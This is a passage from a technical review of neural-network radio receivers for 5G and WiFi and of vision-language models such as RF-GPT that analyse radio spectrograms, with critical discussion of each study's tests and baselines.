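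A more radical method drops pilots and trains the constellation together with the receiver, which brings back part of the autoencoder idea. If the points are arranged irregularly, the receiver can infer how the channel has rotated and scaled them. With 16 points, such a system came within 0.2 dB of a near-optimal classical detector that knew the channel. The learned constellation contributed about 0.5 dB of the gain over LS estimation, and the neural receiver contributed 2.4 dB.

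### Joining channel correction to code decoding

DeepRx corrects for the channel and leaves the error-correcting code to a classical decoder. *FM-Receiver*, by Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University (a different team from DeepReceiver's), does both with one network of twelve transformer blocks. The first six blocks produce soft bits, and in them every cell of the received grid can influence every other. The other six correct errors, using a mask based on the code's parity checks, as in Choukroun and Wolf's decoder.

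That decoder treats each bit as a separate element. FM-Receiver groups the bits of one QAM symbol into a single element, so that both halves of the network use the same units. The work of comparing every pair of elements grows with the square of their number, so putting six bits in each element reduces it by a factor of 36.

Zheng and colleagues trained the network in three stages: first the channel part alone, then the decoding part on soft bits from a simple Gaussian channel, and finally both together. The single network that resulted therefore began as two modules with separate tasks.

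In simulations, a base station with 16 antennas received signals from up to four users at once. The strongest classical baseline used LMMSE for both channel estimation and equalisation, followed by belief propagation. With one user, FM-Receiver needed only 0.3 dB less SNR than this baseline at a BER of one in 100,000. With four users, it needed over 2 dB less than any of the baselines. Zheng and colleagues did not test an iterative classical receiver, which might have narrowed the gap when users interfere with one another.

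The codewords were also short, because the grids had only 4 to 12 subcarriers. With two users, FM-Receiver's gain over the classical baseline was more than 3 dB for QPSK but smaller for 16-QAM and 64-QAM, whose codewords are longer. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to belief propagation, which comes closer to the optimum as codewords grow. The gain might therefore be smaller on a grid of realistic size.

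On an unfamiliar channel model, FM-Receiver kept a lead of about 1 dB over the LMMSE baseline, but two other networks, one convolutional and one a transformer, did worse than the baseline. At high SNR they were little better than a receiver with simple LS estimates. DeepRx had also coped with channel models outside its training set, so neural receivers do not always fail on unfamiliar channels, but good results on familiar channels do not guarantee good results on new ones.

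The network made far fewer errors when its training data was more varied. Zheng and colleagues trained the same network on different sets of simulated channels and tested it at 28 GHz, a much higher frequency than any in training. It got 1.0% of bits wrong when trained on all twelve datasets, 2.7% with four datasets from four different channel models, and 3.3% with six datasets from only two models.

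### Computing cost, live tests and standards

The amount of computation in both DeepRx and an LMMSE receiver grows in proportion to the size of the grid, but DeepRx does more work per cell. Honkala and colleagues expected it to need more computation in practice and left a full comparison for later. Gupta and colleagues, at the test-equipment company VIAVI, looked for a design that needs less. Their network uses only compact filters, and many of its blocks process just half of the values and pass the rest on unchanged. In most tests it needed at most 0.2 dB more SNR than a network with DeepRx's original design, and 0.5 dB more at high speed with one pilot symbol, but the original design used 3.7 times as much energy. Their count of operations treats filters with widely spaced inputs as large filters, but efficient software can skip the gaps, so the real saving may be smaller.

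Training also takes a lot of data. Gupta and colleagues used about 10 million simulated slots, compared with 300,000 for DeepRx. That matters if an operator wants to retrain a receiver for each site.

On an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, FM-Receiver took 5.5 milliseconds to process a batch of eight inputs. The LMMSE receiver with belief propagation took 50 milliseconds, and the version with LS estimates took 11. These timings are a poor guide to performance on the dedicated chips in phones and WiFi cards, which run classical algorithms very efficiently. If each input is one slot, FM-Receiver needed about 0.7 milliseconds per slot, less than the slot's duration of 1 millisecond. This doesn't establish that it is fast enough for live use, because the test grids had only 4 subcarriers, whereas a 5G channel 100 MHz wide has up to 3,276. A receiver would also have to wait for eight slots to arrive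 before processing a batch, unless the slots came from different links.

Zheng and colleagues report that NVIDIA has implemented a convolutional receiver in a real 5G system, and they cite the company's 2024 design for a real-time receiver that complies with the standard. The error rates reported above for neural receivers all come from simulations. Tests on WiFi signals, such as those of DeepWiPHY, belong to a separate line of research.

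Standards bodies have so far adopted machine learning mainly for tasks around the receiver. For 5G-Advanced, the later stage of 5G, Shafi and colleagues list compressing and predicting channel reports, choosing antenna beams and estimating a device's position. A manufacturer can build something like DeepRx into its equipment without waiting for a standard, because the transmitted signal stays the same. Removing pilots or using a learned constellation changes the signal, so the transmitter and receiver would have to agree on it.

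The baseline agreements for 6G largely reuse the waveforms, modulation and codes of 5G, although engineers are still studying changes to modulation and coding. Shafi and colleagues expect the largest further gains to come from using more antennas, at one site or spread over several, and see neural receivers as a useful addition.

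## Tests on WiFi packets (2020 onward)

A recorded WiFi packet, unlike a simulated one, comes without the true bits or the true channel. An ordinary receiver can often recover the bits, but it is least reliable on the weak, distorted packets that would make the best test. In *DeepWiPHY* (2020), Zhang, Doshi and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and the network company Cisco found a way to label such packets. They trained and tested a neural receiver on millions of symbols from a commercial WiFi 6 access point.

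### Four steps of a WiFi 6 receiver

DeepWiPHY receives 802.11ax packets in a 20 MHz channel. This version of WiFi divides the channel into 256 subcarriers instead of 64. Of these, 234 carry data and 8 carry pilots. An ordinary receiver finds the packet, corrects most of the frequency mismatch and takes the Fourier transform. DeepWiPHY then replaces four steps: measuring the channel, correcting the rotation shared by all subcarriers, correcting the rotation that differs between them, and equalising the signal.

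The rotation that differs between subcarriers arises because the transmitter and receiver clocks run at slightly different rates, so the receiver's samples slowly slip in time. A time slip turns each subcarrier by an angle proportional to its frequency. The gain during a data symbol is therefore

H_D[k] = H_T[k] × e^(−j(ω + 2πτkΔf))

where H_T[k] is the gain measured in the training field, ω the shared rotation, τ the time slip and Δf the spacing between subcarriers. A slip of one sample (50 nanoseconds) turns neighbouring subcarriers by only 1.4 degrees relative to each other, but this adds up to about 170 degrees at the edge of the channel. An ordinary receiver plots the rotation of the eight pilots against their subcarrier numbers and fits a straight line. The line's height at the centre gives ω and its slope gives τ.

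Zhang and colleagues built this structure into their design. They split the data subcarriers into 13 groups of 18 neighbours and gave each group two networks, each with five layers of 600 units. One network receives the training fields and outputs a correction for the channel. The other also receives the pilots and outputs a correction for the rotations. Multiplying the received value by both corrections gives an estimate of the transmitted point, and training reduces the average squared distance between this estimate and the true point. An ordinary demapper then turns these estimates into soft bits, and an ordinary decoder corrects the errors.

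Many earlier researchers trained their networks to output the true channel, which only a simulator can supply. Using the transmitted points as labels instead made it possible to train on real packets.

### A second radio beside the access point

To get those labels, Zhang and colleagues used two software radios to record each transmission as the access point sent random text to a Samsung phone a few metres away. One radio stood about 10 cm from the access point, where the SNR was above 50 dB and an ordinary receiver made almost no errors. The researchers used the points decoded from this recording as the true symbols. The other radio recorded the same packets at one of 12 locations in a large office, where they arrived with more noise and echoes.

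The two radios started recording up to 20 milliseconds apart, so the researchers had to work out which recordings were of the same packet. For each packet, they used the timestamp in the nearest beacon from the access point to calculate when the access point had sent it, then paired the two recordings.

This method only works if the nearby radio decodes correctly. With 1024-QAM, the densest constellation in the study, an ordinary receiver sometimes lost too many packets even at 50 dB, so the recordings contain only 64-QAM and 256-QAM. They hold about 14 million OFDM symbols at SNRs from 27 to 39 dB, so none of the recorded signals were very weak.

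The simulated dataset was larger, with 110 million symbols, and included 1024-QAM. It covered six standard indoor channel models, from a single path to a large hall with many echoes. Each model was simulated with three combinations of hardware flaws such as amplifier distortion.

### Results on simulated and recorded packets

On simulated 64-QAM packets at an SNR of 29 dB, DeepWiPHY reduced the packet error rate from 11% to 6.8%. The test had 1,800 packets at each SNR, so about 122 were lost instead of 198, which is too large a difference to be chance. An ordinary receiver would need about 1.5 dB more SNR to do as well.

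DeepWiPHY stopped reducing packet loss above about 37 dB, where it lost slightly more packets than the ordinary receiver. It still made fewer bit errors before decoding up to 39 dB, but those errors were probably harder for the decoder to correct. The gains were smaller for 256-QAM and 1024-QAM.

The 11% figure comes from the simplest ordinary receiver in the comparison, which measured each subcarrier separately. Zhang and colleagues also tested one that averaged the estimates of nine neighbouring subcarriers, and another that estimated the channel in the time domain. Both use the similarity between nearby subcarriers' gains to reduce noise. DeepWiPHY made clearly fewer bit errors than these two receivers on the two channel models with the fewest echoes, but a comparable number on the other four. Much of its advantage over the simplest receiver may therefore come from noise reduction that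 classical methods can also provide.

A network trained only on simulated data did slightly worse on recorded packets than the simplest ordinary receiver. Zhang and colleagues then trained it further on about 85% of the recorded symbols and tested it on the other 15%. After this training, it made clearly fewer bit errors than the ordinary receivers for both 64-QAM and 256-QAM. The researchers do not state a corresponding reduction in packet errors.

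They also do not report keeping any location out of training, and they average their results over packets from all the locations. The text was random, so the network could not have memorised the messages, but it could have learned the 12 locations' typical channels, or the flaws of this access point and these radios. Many WiFi sensing experiments have the same weakness. Only the network trained on simulations was tested on unfamiliar real channels, and it did not beat the ordinary receiver in that test.

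Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance might depend on the location or the device. They suggest that each receiver could keep training after installation, using packets with valid checksums as labelled examples. This would need no second radio, though the receiver would learn only from packets it could already decode.

The network was also larger than necessary, since a much simpler version with convolutional layers performed better in one trial. Without parallel computing, the main version took 80 milliseconds per symbol on a laptop, ten times as long as the ordinary receiver in the same software. Both were far too slow for live use, since a symbol lasts about 13 microseconds plus its prefix.

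### Learned blocks on a reconfigurable chip

In *Neural Network-based OFDM Receiver for Resource Constrained IoT Devices* (2022), Soltani, Cheng and colleagues at Northeastern University designed an 802.11a receiver for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Speed was a central concern in the design. The receiver uses separate neural networks to measure the channel, convert points to soft bits and correct errors, but keeps an ordinary equaliser. With this design, an engineer can find out which block is failing and switch it back to the ordinary version.

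The channel network receives the samples of the long training patterns and outputs 52 gains. To train it, Soltani and colleagues simulated preambles without noise and calculated the exact gains by simple division. They then added noise to the input but kept the exact gains as labels, so the network learned to remove the noise. The demapper has about 100 weights and handles only 16-QAM. The decoder is a recurrent network with 2.7 million weights.

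On simulated packets, the three networks used together made 61% fewer bit errors than the ordinary receiver, which measured the channel by plain division. Replacing only the channel estimator removed 86% of the errors according to one passage in the paper, but up to 86% according to another. If 86% is the average, adding the other two networks made the receiver worse. Training all three networks jointly raised the reduction in errors to 77%.

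The improvement was much smaller over the air, at 10%. Soltani and colleagues recorded about 17,000 test packets in an office with ceiling-mounted radios. The lowest SNR in these recordings was 11 dB, compared with 2 dB in the simulation, which may explain part of the difference. They first had to retrain the channel network on another 35,000 packets from the same radios, so the test did not measure how well it works in an unfamiliar place.

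In a companion paper, *Automated deep learning-based wide-band receiver*, Azari, Cheng and colleagues (2022) added a learned equaliser and tested the combined receiver on packets sent through a large channel emulator. The emulated links had no direct path between transmitter and receiver, and the networks had not been trained on them. At first the receiver made more bit errors than the ordinary receiver. After further training on 4,000 packets from the emulator at each SNR, it made considerably fewer.

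Even after compression, the three networks of Soltani and colleagues needed 79 times as many operations as the classical methods. The decoder accounted for almost all of these operations. It replaces the Viterbi algorithm, the step where a network has the least room to improve on the classical method. The learned demapper needed only about a third as many operations as the ordinary one. The compressed channel network took 0.33 milliseconds on the FPGA, enough time for about 80 standard 802.11a symbols to arrive.

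More recent hardware is much faster. In *FPGA-Based Wi-Fi Channel Estimation with a Reliability-Gated Binary Residual Network*, Zhou and Huang (2026) used a neural network for only the channel estimate in a receiver for the later 802.11n standard. About 96% of the network's 180,000 parameters are single bits, so the chip can replace most multiplications with bit comparisons. In a simulation of the circuit, an estimate took 7.1 microseconds and was ready 8.6 microseconds before the receiver's deadline.

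Their design also deals with the difficulty that DeepWiPHY had at high SNR, where an ordinary estimate is already good and a network can easily make it worse. Leaving out a scaling factor, the final estimate is

H = A + (1 − g) D

where A is the average of the two ordinary measurements from the long training patterns, D is the network's correction and g is a number between 0 and 1. The chip calculates g from how well the two measurements agree. If they are nearly identical, there is little noise, so g is close to 1 and the correction has little effect. The average g rose from 0.27 at 0 dB to 0.93 at 40 dB. Without this control, the same kind of network had a channel error 5.1 dB higher at 40 dB.

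Zhou and Huang compared packet errors under conditions where the channel estimator in openwifi, an open-source WiFi design, lost between 10% and 90% of packets. In simulation, plain division lost 627 of 1,000 packets, openwifi's estimator lost 485, and the neural network lost 387, 20.2% fewer than openwifi's. The network's channel error was within 0.2 dB of that of an LMMSE estimator that used the statistics of the simulated channel, but was not lower overall. When trained on six channel models at once, the network did better than an LMMSE estimator that used their pooled statistics.

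The complete receiver also ran on an FPGA board, where its packet error rate agreed with the software version's. The board processed stored signals instead of packets received over the air. The simulated channels stayed constant during each packet and had no added frequency mismatch.

### Adapting to each packet

*Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a receiver that adjusts itself on each packet instead of being trained for every place it might be used. It uses the known training patterns in the preamble as labelled examples. Gerson and colleagues tested the method over the air on 802.11a packets, using a small convolutional equaliser with about 1,800 weights. An ordinary formula converted the equaliser's output into soft bits.

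A preamble is too short to retrain even a small network from scratch. The method therefore describes the network's weights by a shorter list of numbers, z, and uses a map learned in advance to convert z into weights. It treats z as something that drifts from packet to packet and follows it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking moving objects. For each known symbol, the filter first predicts z from its previous value. It then runs the network and compares the output with the correct answer:

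new z = predicted z + K × (correct answer − network's output)

The matrix K determines how far each error moves z. K is larger when the estimate of z is more uncertain and smaller when the assumed observation noise is higher. The filter also has to store an uncertainty value for every pair of numbers it tracks. For 1,800 weights, this would take a table of over 3 million entries, so tracking a shorter list saves a lot of work.

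The adaptive receiver and an ordinary receiver with LMMSE equalisation processed the same packets, so the channels were identical. The adaptive receiver worked reliably over a wider range of conditions, especially at low SNR and with a large frequency mismatch between the radios. A good receiver corrects most of this mismatch before equalisation, so the size of the advantage depends on how well the ordinary receiver corrected it. Gerson and colleagues measured only bit errors and call the experiment a proof of concept.

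Adapting the network to each packet took 10.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while running the adapted network took less than 0.1 milliseconds. The "Ode to Joy" packet lasts 44 microseconds, so about 240 such packets could arrive while the network adapts to one. The method is fast enough for stored recordings or a link that rarely sends packets, but a busy WiFi network would need much faster hardware.

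The method also depends on what it learned beforehand. In simulations with a different neural receiver, it got fewer than 1% of bits wrong with a map learned in advance and more than 11% wrong without one. When Gerson and colleagues trained it on channels from one simulator and tested it on channels from another, it still worked, but now only about as well as the best methods that track all the weights directly. They expect it to suit gradual changes better than sudden ones.

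### Decoding without pilots

All the receivers described so far measure the channel from known symbols. In *A Transformer for Joint Multi-Receiver Pilotless Wi-Fi Decoding*, Tardy, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) tried to decode without known symbols while keeping an ordinary transmitter. In their simulation, a user sends one OFDM symbol with 16-QAM on 72 subcarriers, and up to five access points receive it at different places in a room. A transformer with about 135,000 weights combines the received signals.

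The network takes three numbers for each subcarrier at each access point: the I and Q parts of the received value and the noise power. Four transformer layers combine information across all these inputs. For each subcarrier, the network then averages the results over the access points and outputs four soft bits, which go to an ordinary LDPC decoder. Tardy and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of access points.

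With one access point, about 10% of the bits were wrong after decoding, even at 10 dB per data bit. With two, the bit error rate fell to about one in 1,000 near 8 dB. With four, it fell below one in 100,000 at around 6 dB, and with five, it did so at around 4 dB. The paper also reports a rate of about one in 100 million for five access points near 6 dB. Each test set had 20.7 million bits, so that rate would mean about two wrong bits across all ten training runs, too few for a reliable estimate.

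The networks with two or more access points performed at least as well as an ideal single-antenna receiver with exact knowledge of the channel. But five access points with equally strong signals collect five times as much signal energy as one, a gain of 7 dB, and are unlikely to all be in a deep fade on the same subcarrier. The abstract mentions a comparison with maximum-ratio combining, the standard way to add signals from several antennas, but the experiment used the single-antenna receiver. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the network and how much from the extra antennas.

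The comparison also penalised the ordinary receiver by about 0.7 dB for using pilots in two of every 14 symbols. That pilot layout is closer to the 5G layout DeepRx uses than to a WiFi packet. A WiFi receiver measures the channel from the preamble, which it needs anyway to find the packet and synchronise with it. Tardy and colleagues assumed that both of those steps had already been done perfectly.

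### The 90-degree ambiguity

It is surprising that this receiver works at all, because 16-QAM looks the same after a quarter turn. Multiplying a point I + jQ by j rotates it by 90 degrees and gives −Q + jI. Both parts of a 16-QAM point take the same four levels, which are symmetric about zero, so the rotated point is always another point of the constellation. If the channel gain is h and the transmitter sends x, then

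h × x = (−jh) × (jx)

The received signal is therefore the same if the channel is rotated 90 degrees one way and all the data 90 degrees the other way. The same is true for rotations of 180 and 270 degrees. If all four versions of the channel are equally likely and the data are random, no receiver can tell from these values which one is correct. More subcarriers don't help, because the data on all of them can rotate together. More access points don't help either, because they all receive the same data.

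Two of the four bits in a 16-QAM point give the signs of its real and imaginary parts, and the other two indicate whether each part has an inner or an outer level. A receiver that picked one of the four rotations at random would get half of the sign bits and a quarter of the level bits wrong on average. That is 37.5% of all the bits, far more than the code in this experiment could repair. But the network with one access point got only about 10% of the bits wrong, and the networks with more access points got very few wrong.

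Tardy and colleagues don't discuss this ambiguity, but their set-up suggests that the networks found the correct rotation using regularities in the training channels. Those channels all came from one simulated room with the access points in fixed positions. The test channels came from the same room, with the user at other random positions in the same area. The networks must have had some other clue to the rotation, and it could not have come from the error-correcting code, because they were trained without the decoder and produced their soft bits before decoding. It also could not have come from the noise power, which contains no information about phase.

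The networks may have learned how the room's geometry affects the phase, or they may have relied on how the simulator sets the phase. Any clue from geometry would be sensitive to the user's exact position, since at 5 GHz, moving 1.5 cm farther from an access point changes the direct path's phase by 90 degrees.

Neither clue is likely to work with ordinary radios, because the phase difference between a transmitter's oscillator and a receiver's is effectively random. Rotating each simulated channel by a random angle, the same for all subcarriers and access points, would be a simple test of the inference. If it is right, the networks' errors would rise sharply. Training in one room and testing in another would show whether the networks also depend on the room in other ways.

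Other pilotless receivers avoid the ambiguity by changing the transmitted signal. *End-to-end Learning for OFDM* (Ait Aoudia and Hoydis, 2020) either adds pilots on top of ordinary QAM data or trains a new constellation together with the receiver. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) also uses a custom constellation. Language models wrote and improved its receiver programs, some of which matched the best neural receivers without containing a neural network.

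With an ordinary WiFi signal, a receiver could tell which of the four rotations is correct from a single known symbol, if that symbol arrived clearly enough. It could also try all four and keep the one whose decoded bits pass the code's parity checks, as long as rotated codewords fail those checks.

### Which steps were learned

None of these systems learned to find a packet in a recording. DeepReceiver included fine timing in its network, but its signals were simulated and did not follow the WiFi standard. In the table, "ordinary" means conventional signal processing did the step.

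| System | Test signals | Finding the packet and synchronising | Measuring the channel | Equalisation | Points to soft bits | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWiPHY (Zhang and colleagues) | Simulated and recorded | Ordinary | Learned | Learned | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Soltani and colleagues | Simulated and recorded | Ordinary | Learned | Ordinary | Learned | Learned |
| Azari and colleagues, combined receiver | Simulated and emulated | Ordinary | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
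| Zhou and Huang | Simulated, some replayed on a chip | Ordinary | Ordinary, with a learned correction | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Gerson and colleagues, WiFi test | Over the air | Ordinary | Learned, adapted on each preamble | Learned, adapted on each preamble | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Tardy and colleagues | Simulated | Assumed perfect | Learned, without pilots | Learned | Learned | Ordinary |

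## Language models trained to take radio signals as input (2023 onward)

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are normally short pieces of text, so researchers have to convert a radio signal into tokens before the model can process it. From 2023 they tried writing the signal's samples out as numbers, drawing them as pictures, and training an encoder to convert raw IQ samples directly. Most of the resulting systems name or describe signals in words rather than recover their bits.

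### Inferring a channel from examples

A language model can often pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. This suits radio well because the known training symbols in a packet are already worked examples. Each pairs a value the transmitter sent with the value that arrived.

Suppose the input holds k such pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), all of which passed through the same unknown gain h, followed by a new received value y. The task is to work out which constellation point was sent. If the known symbols have magnitude 1, a classical receiver estimates the gain as

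ĥ = (x₁* y₁ + … + xₖ* yₖ) / k

where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. It then picks the point nearest to y / ĥ. The average squared error of ĥ is N₀ / k. In the noisy QPSK example at the start, where N₀ was 0.25 and the gain had power 0.5, one pair gives an error half as strong as the gain itself, and sixteen pairs reduce it to a thirty-second.

Researchers have trained transformers to do this on simulated channels. They have also converted received symbols to text and prompted pretrained language models to detect new ones. A trained transformer can learn which gains are common as well as how to average the examples, so the fair baseline is MMSE estimation, which uses the same statistics. DeepRx, whose weights stay fixed, already does in-context learning by this definition, so the idea is less new than its name makes it sound.

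Writing a signal as text takes many tokens. If a sample such as −0.093 + 0.907j takes ten, one millisecond of a WiFi channel takes 200,000. The survey *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which lists signal detection among the uses of adapted language models, describes the mismatch between continuous signals and discrete text as a basic difficulty. Many designs therefore skip the text and use a small trained layer to convert channel measurements into vectors the same size as the language model's token vectors. One system in the survey, LLM4XCE, makes one such vector per antenna.

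Speed is the other difficulty. Cheng, Liu and colleagues report in *Large Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) that the steps of a mobile receiver have to finish within about a millisecond, and that the most demanding services must deliver 99.999% of small packets. They estimate that a typical base station has about a hundredth of the computing power of a language model's servers. LLM4CP, which predicts how a channel will change, uses only six layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so it runs about as fast as a conventional small network.

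In *Seeing Radio*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on plots of simulated signals. The models had to choose each signal's modulation from ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Without examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, chose correctly 12.7% of the time from spectrograms and 15.4% from line graphs of I and Q. With two example images per candidate, its accuracy rose to 30.7% and 36.3%. The smallest version of GPT-5 gained less from examples and did not always improve with the second one.

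The researchers conclude that the models know almost nothing about such plots and don't learn about them from examples in the prompt. The first claim fits the results, but the second is too strong, because twenty labelled pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy. That was still far below the 77% it reached on either kind of picture after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

### How RF-GPT works

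Zou, Tian and colleagues, based mainly at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, took the approach further in *RF-GPT* (February 2026). They wanted one model that could answer many kinds of question about a stretch of spectrum.

RF-GPT cuts a radio recording into blocks of 512 samples and takes the Fourier transform of each, which gives the strength at 512 frequencies. It converts the strengths to decibels, discards the phase and draws the result as a coloured image of 512 by 512 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder processes the image in patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges them into 324 tokens. A small network converts these tokens to the language model's format, and RF-GPT places them before the question. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, as it would for a photograph.

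MATLAB's standard waveform generators produced signals for six technologies, namely 5G, LTE, 3G, WiFi, Bluetooth and the satellite television standard DVB-S2. A second generator, TorchSig, produced scenes with 57 modulations. The exact description of each scene came from the generator's settings, with no labelling by hand, and a text-only language model turned the descriptions into questions and answers. This gave about 120,000 scenes and 625,000 question-answer pairs.

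In the main version, Zou and colleagues trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The encoder had been trained on ordinary images, but its output still contained enough detail to tell the six technologies apart. Replacing the colours with shades of grey lowered every score, and accuracy on the technology test fell from 99.6% to 89.5%.

The table compares percentages for the 7-billion-parameter version, untuned models and two kinds of guessing. In the last three rows, the untuned figure is for the general-purpose models as a group.

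| Task | Random guess | Always the commonest answer | Untuned model | RF-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and link direction | 5.3 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 99.6 |
| Number of WiFi users | 9.6 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 70.2 |
| Settings of a 5G signal | 23.7 | 29.0 | about 20 | 77.0 |
| Overlap between signals | 19.4 | 41.3 | 11–16 | 83.6 |
| Modulations in a scene | 1.1 | 3.3 | under 2 | 68.1 |

(For overlap, the scores that the paper gives at three levels of difficulty average about 20%, not 11 to 16%. Either figure is well below the commonest-answer baseline.)

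In the first task, the model identifies the technology and, where it applies, whether the signal is an uplink from a phone or a downlink to it. RF-GPT's exact score is 99.64%, up from 4.98%. A score of 99.64% would mean 29 mistakes in 8,000, but the paper's error analysis reports 18. In all or nearly all of the mistakes, the model confuses uplink with downlink within one technology.

In the WiFi user-counting task, the model only has to pick a range, such as 16 to 30 users, at two of the three levels. At the third, it rounds numbers above ten to the nearest ten. RF-GPT did better on 802.11be, the newest version in the test, than on 802.11ax. The simulated 802.11ax access points often used separate beams to serve several users at once on the same subcarriers. Those users' signals overlap in the spectrogram, which shows signal strength, so it gives little sign of how many users there are.

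### What the comparison measures

The untuned model scores about as well as guessing, but it may never have seen pictures from these generators, while the tuned model saw thousands. The test scenes are new but come from the same generators, with the same ranges of settings, as the training pictures. Zou and colleagues say they have not tested unfamiliar bandwidths or other operating conditions.

In tests with heavier distortion than in training, most kinds of distortion had little effect on answers to questions about 5G settings. The exception was an imbalance between the I and Q components, which adds a faint mirror image of each signal to the spectrogram. The score fell from 75.3% at the mildest imbalance to 70.2% at the strongest.

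On the modulation test, a model scores zero for a scene if it reports the wrong number of signals, even if every name it gives is right. The names must also be in order of start time. General models nearly always miscounted. RF-GPT counted correctly about 98% of the time, but at the hardest level, with all 57 modulations to choose from, it named every signal correctly in only 9.2% of scenes.

We can conclude little from the GPT-5 result on technologies. Zou and colleagues report that the model gave no consistent correct predictions under their parser, the program that extracts an answer from the model's text. Random labels would be right about one time in twenty, so the format of the answers may have been part of the problem. GPT-5 is also no longer a frontier model.

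Other networks trained on the same scenes provide a more useful comparison. On 5G settings, a vision transformer with a separate output for each question reached 76.4%, almost the same as RF-GPT's 77.0%, though it needed 30 passes through the data instead of three. On the modulation test, a standard object detector scored higher than RF-GPT at naming broad families (89.5% to 82.4%) but lower at naming exact types (24.8% to 47.8%). The language model's main benefit is therefore that it answers many kinds of question through one interface, though specialised networks can sometimes match its accuracy.

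RF-GPT can also answer some questions it was not trained on. It was always right about whether a scene contained bursts, compared with 50% of the time for the untuned model. It was right 62.8% of the time about whether different kinds of signal were present together, compared with 48.7% for the untuned model.

The model's accuracy depended as much on the training questions as on the pictures. When Zou and colleagues trained it on the same scenes but repeated a single instruction, to describe the spectrogram, it scored 38.7% on the technology test. A later section discusses whether this kind of fine-tuning brings out an ability or creates one.

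### RF-GPT on real recordings

In *RF-Analyzer*, Bara, Bariah and colleagues (2026) tested RF-GPT, without further training, on signals recorded over the air in Abu Dhabi. Several of them also worked on RF-GPT. They recorded six scenes three times each and asked the models to analyse an image of each recording.

The comparison covered five coarse attributes of a signal, including whether it was continuous or came in bursts, whether its bandwidth was narrow, medium or wide, and which broad family it belonged to, such as cellular or broadcast. On five ordinary scenes, RF-GPT got 96% of these right, compared with 32% for the untuned Qwen model and 60% for Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The models sometimes copied the recording's sample rate from the prompt and gave it as the signal's bandwidth. Qwen did this in 55% of its bandwidth estimates, Llama in 70% and RF-GPT in 15%.

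RF-GPT was much worse at naming signals than at identifying their attributes. In the sample answers, it labels FM radio as DVB-S2, a WiFi signal as on-off keying (a simple modulation that switches a carrier on and off), and a 2G or 4G downlink as a 5G uplink. All three scenes still received full marks because the scoring counts only the broad signal family. A scene of pulsed devices at 433 MHz also received full marks, although the sample answer describes the signal as continuous. The researchers wrote the answer key by reading the displays themselves and checking their readings against the national frequency plan.

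FM radio and the 433 MHz devices were not among the six technologies in RF-GPT's training, so it had no correct label for them in that part of its data. WiFi was among the six, so the mistake on WiFi is more significant. The images may partly explain the errors, since they came from different software and had axes and a title, which the training images lacked. RF-GPT scored 99.6% on generated scenes but did not reliably identify real signals.

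The sixth scene was a Bluetooth mouse inside a shielding bag, which let only faint bursts through. RF-GPT got 40% of the attributes right and reported two overlapping signals instead of one. Both general models reported no signal.

### What a picture keeps

A spectrogram shows where a signal lies in time and frequency, but some modulations differ mainly in phase, which it shows less well. In *Seeing Radio*, Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 40,000 images of simulated signals. On phase-shift keying, the family that includes BPSK and QPSK, the model chose correctly 33% of the time from spectrograms and 95% of the time from graphs of I and Q. Spectrograms worked better for OFDM signals, where the main clue is the number of subcarriers. The model chose correctly 89% of the time from spectrograms and 43% from the graphs.

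On signals without noise, accuracy over all modulations was almost the same for the two kinds of picture, at 77.7% and 77.2%. Putting them side by side in one image raised it to 89.5%. A version trained and tested with noise reached 62% on the combined image at an SNR of 10 dB and 86% at 35 dB.

RF-GPT tests ways to put the phase back into the spectrogram, using a smaller version of the model trained briefly on three kinds of image. In classifying broad modulation families, the model scored 63.0% with images showing only signal strength, 52.5% with a second panel coloured by phase, and 26.4% with strength and phase mixed in the three colour channels. The phase added real information, but the vision encoder had not been pretrained on images like these. A line graph of I and Q also contains the phase, but looks more like the charts in ordinary image collections, which may be why it helped.

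*PReD* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its model four pictures of every signal: a spectrogram, a frequency spectrum, a graph of I and Q, and a scatter plot of the samples in the complex plane. The model receives all four as images, although the paper describes some of them as raw waveforms. The model combines a vision encoder with an 8-billion-parameter language model and was trained on 1.33 million question-answer pairs about radio and radar, mixed with general image data.

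PReD named the modulation correctly 72.0% of the time with all four pictures, 50.8% with only the I and Q graph, and 30.2% with only the spectrogram. The single-picture scores may be too low, because the model normally received four pictures and the missing ones were left blank. Still, the spectrogram's lower score is consistent with *Seeing Radio*, which also found that a spectrogram alone is a weak basis for naming a modulation.

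Han and colleagues trained PReD for this task on one public simulated dataset, RadioML2016.10a. It scored 66.0% on an earlier dataset from the same series, a modest drop. The questions usually offer four named options and "unable to answer", which makes them easier than choosing among all 11 modulations in the dataset.

PReD scored 69.4% on 458 multiple-choice questions about identifying individual transmitters. The paper describes the test signals as real recordings in one passage, but in another it says the dataset combines real and simulated variations.

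### Raw samples as input

*LEMMO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, Zhejiang University, November 2026) presents a system that accepts up to eight million IQ samples and uses no pictures.

LEMMO scales the recording by its largest I or Q value, which preserves the phase and relative amplitudes. It then groups every 16 samples into a token, so an 802.11a symbol would become exactly five tokens. A 12-layer encoder processes the tokens with a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the recording's length rather than its square. Li and colleagues trained the encoder without labels by hiding half of the tokens and having it reconstruct the missing samples.

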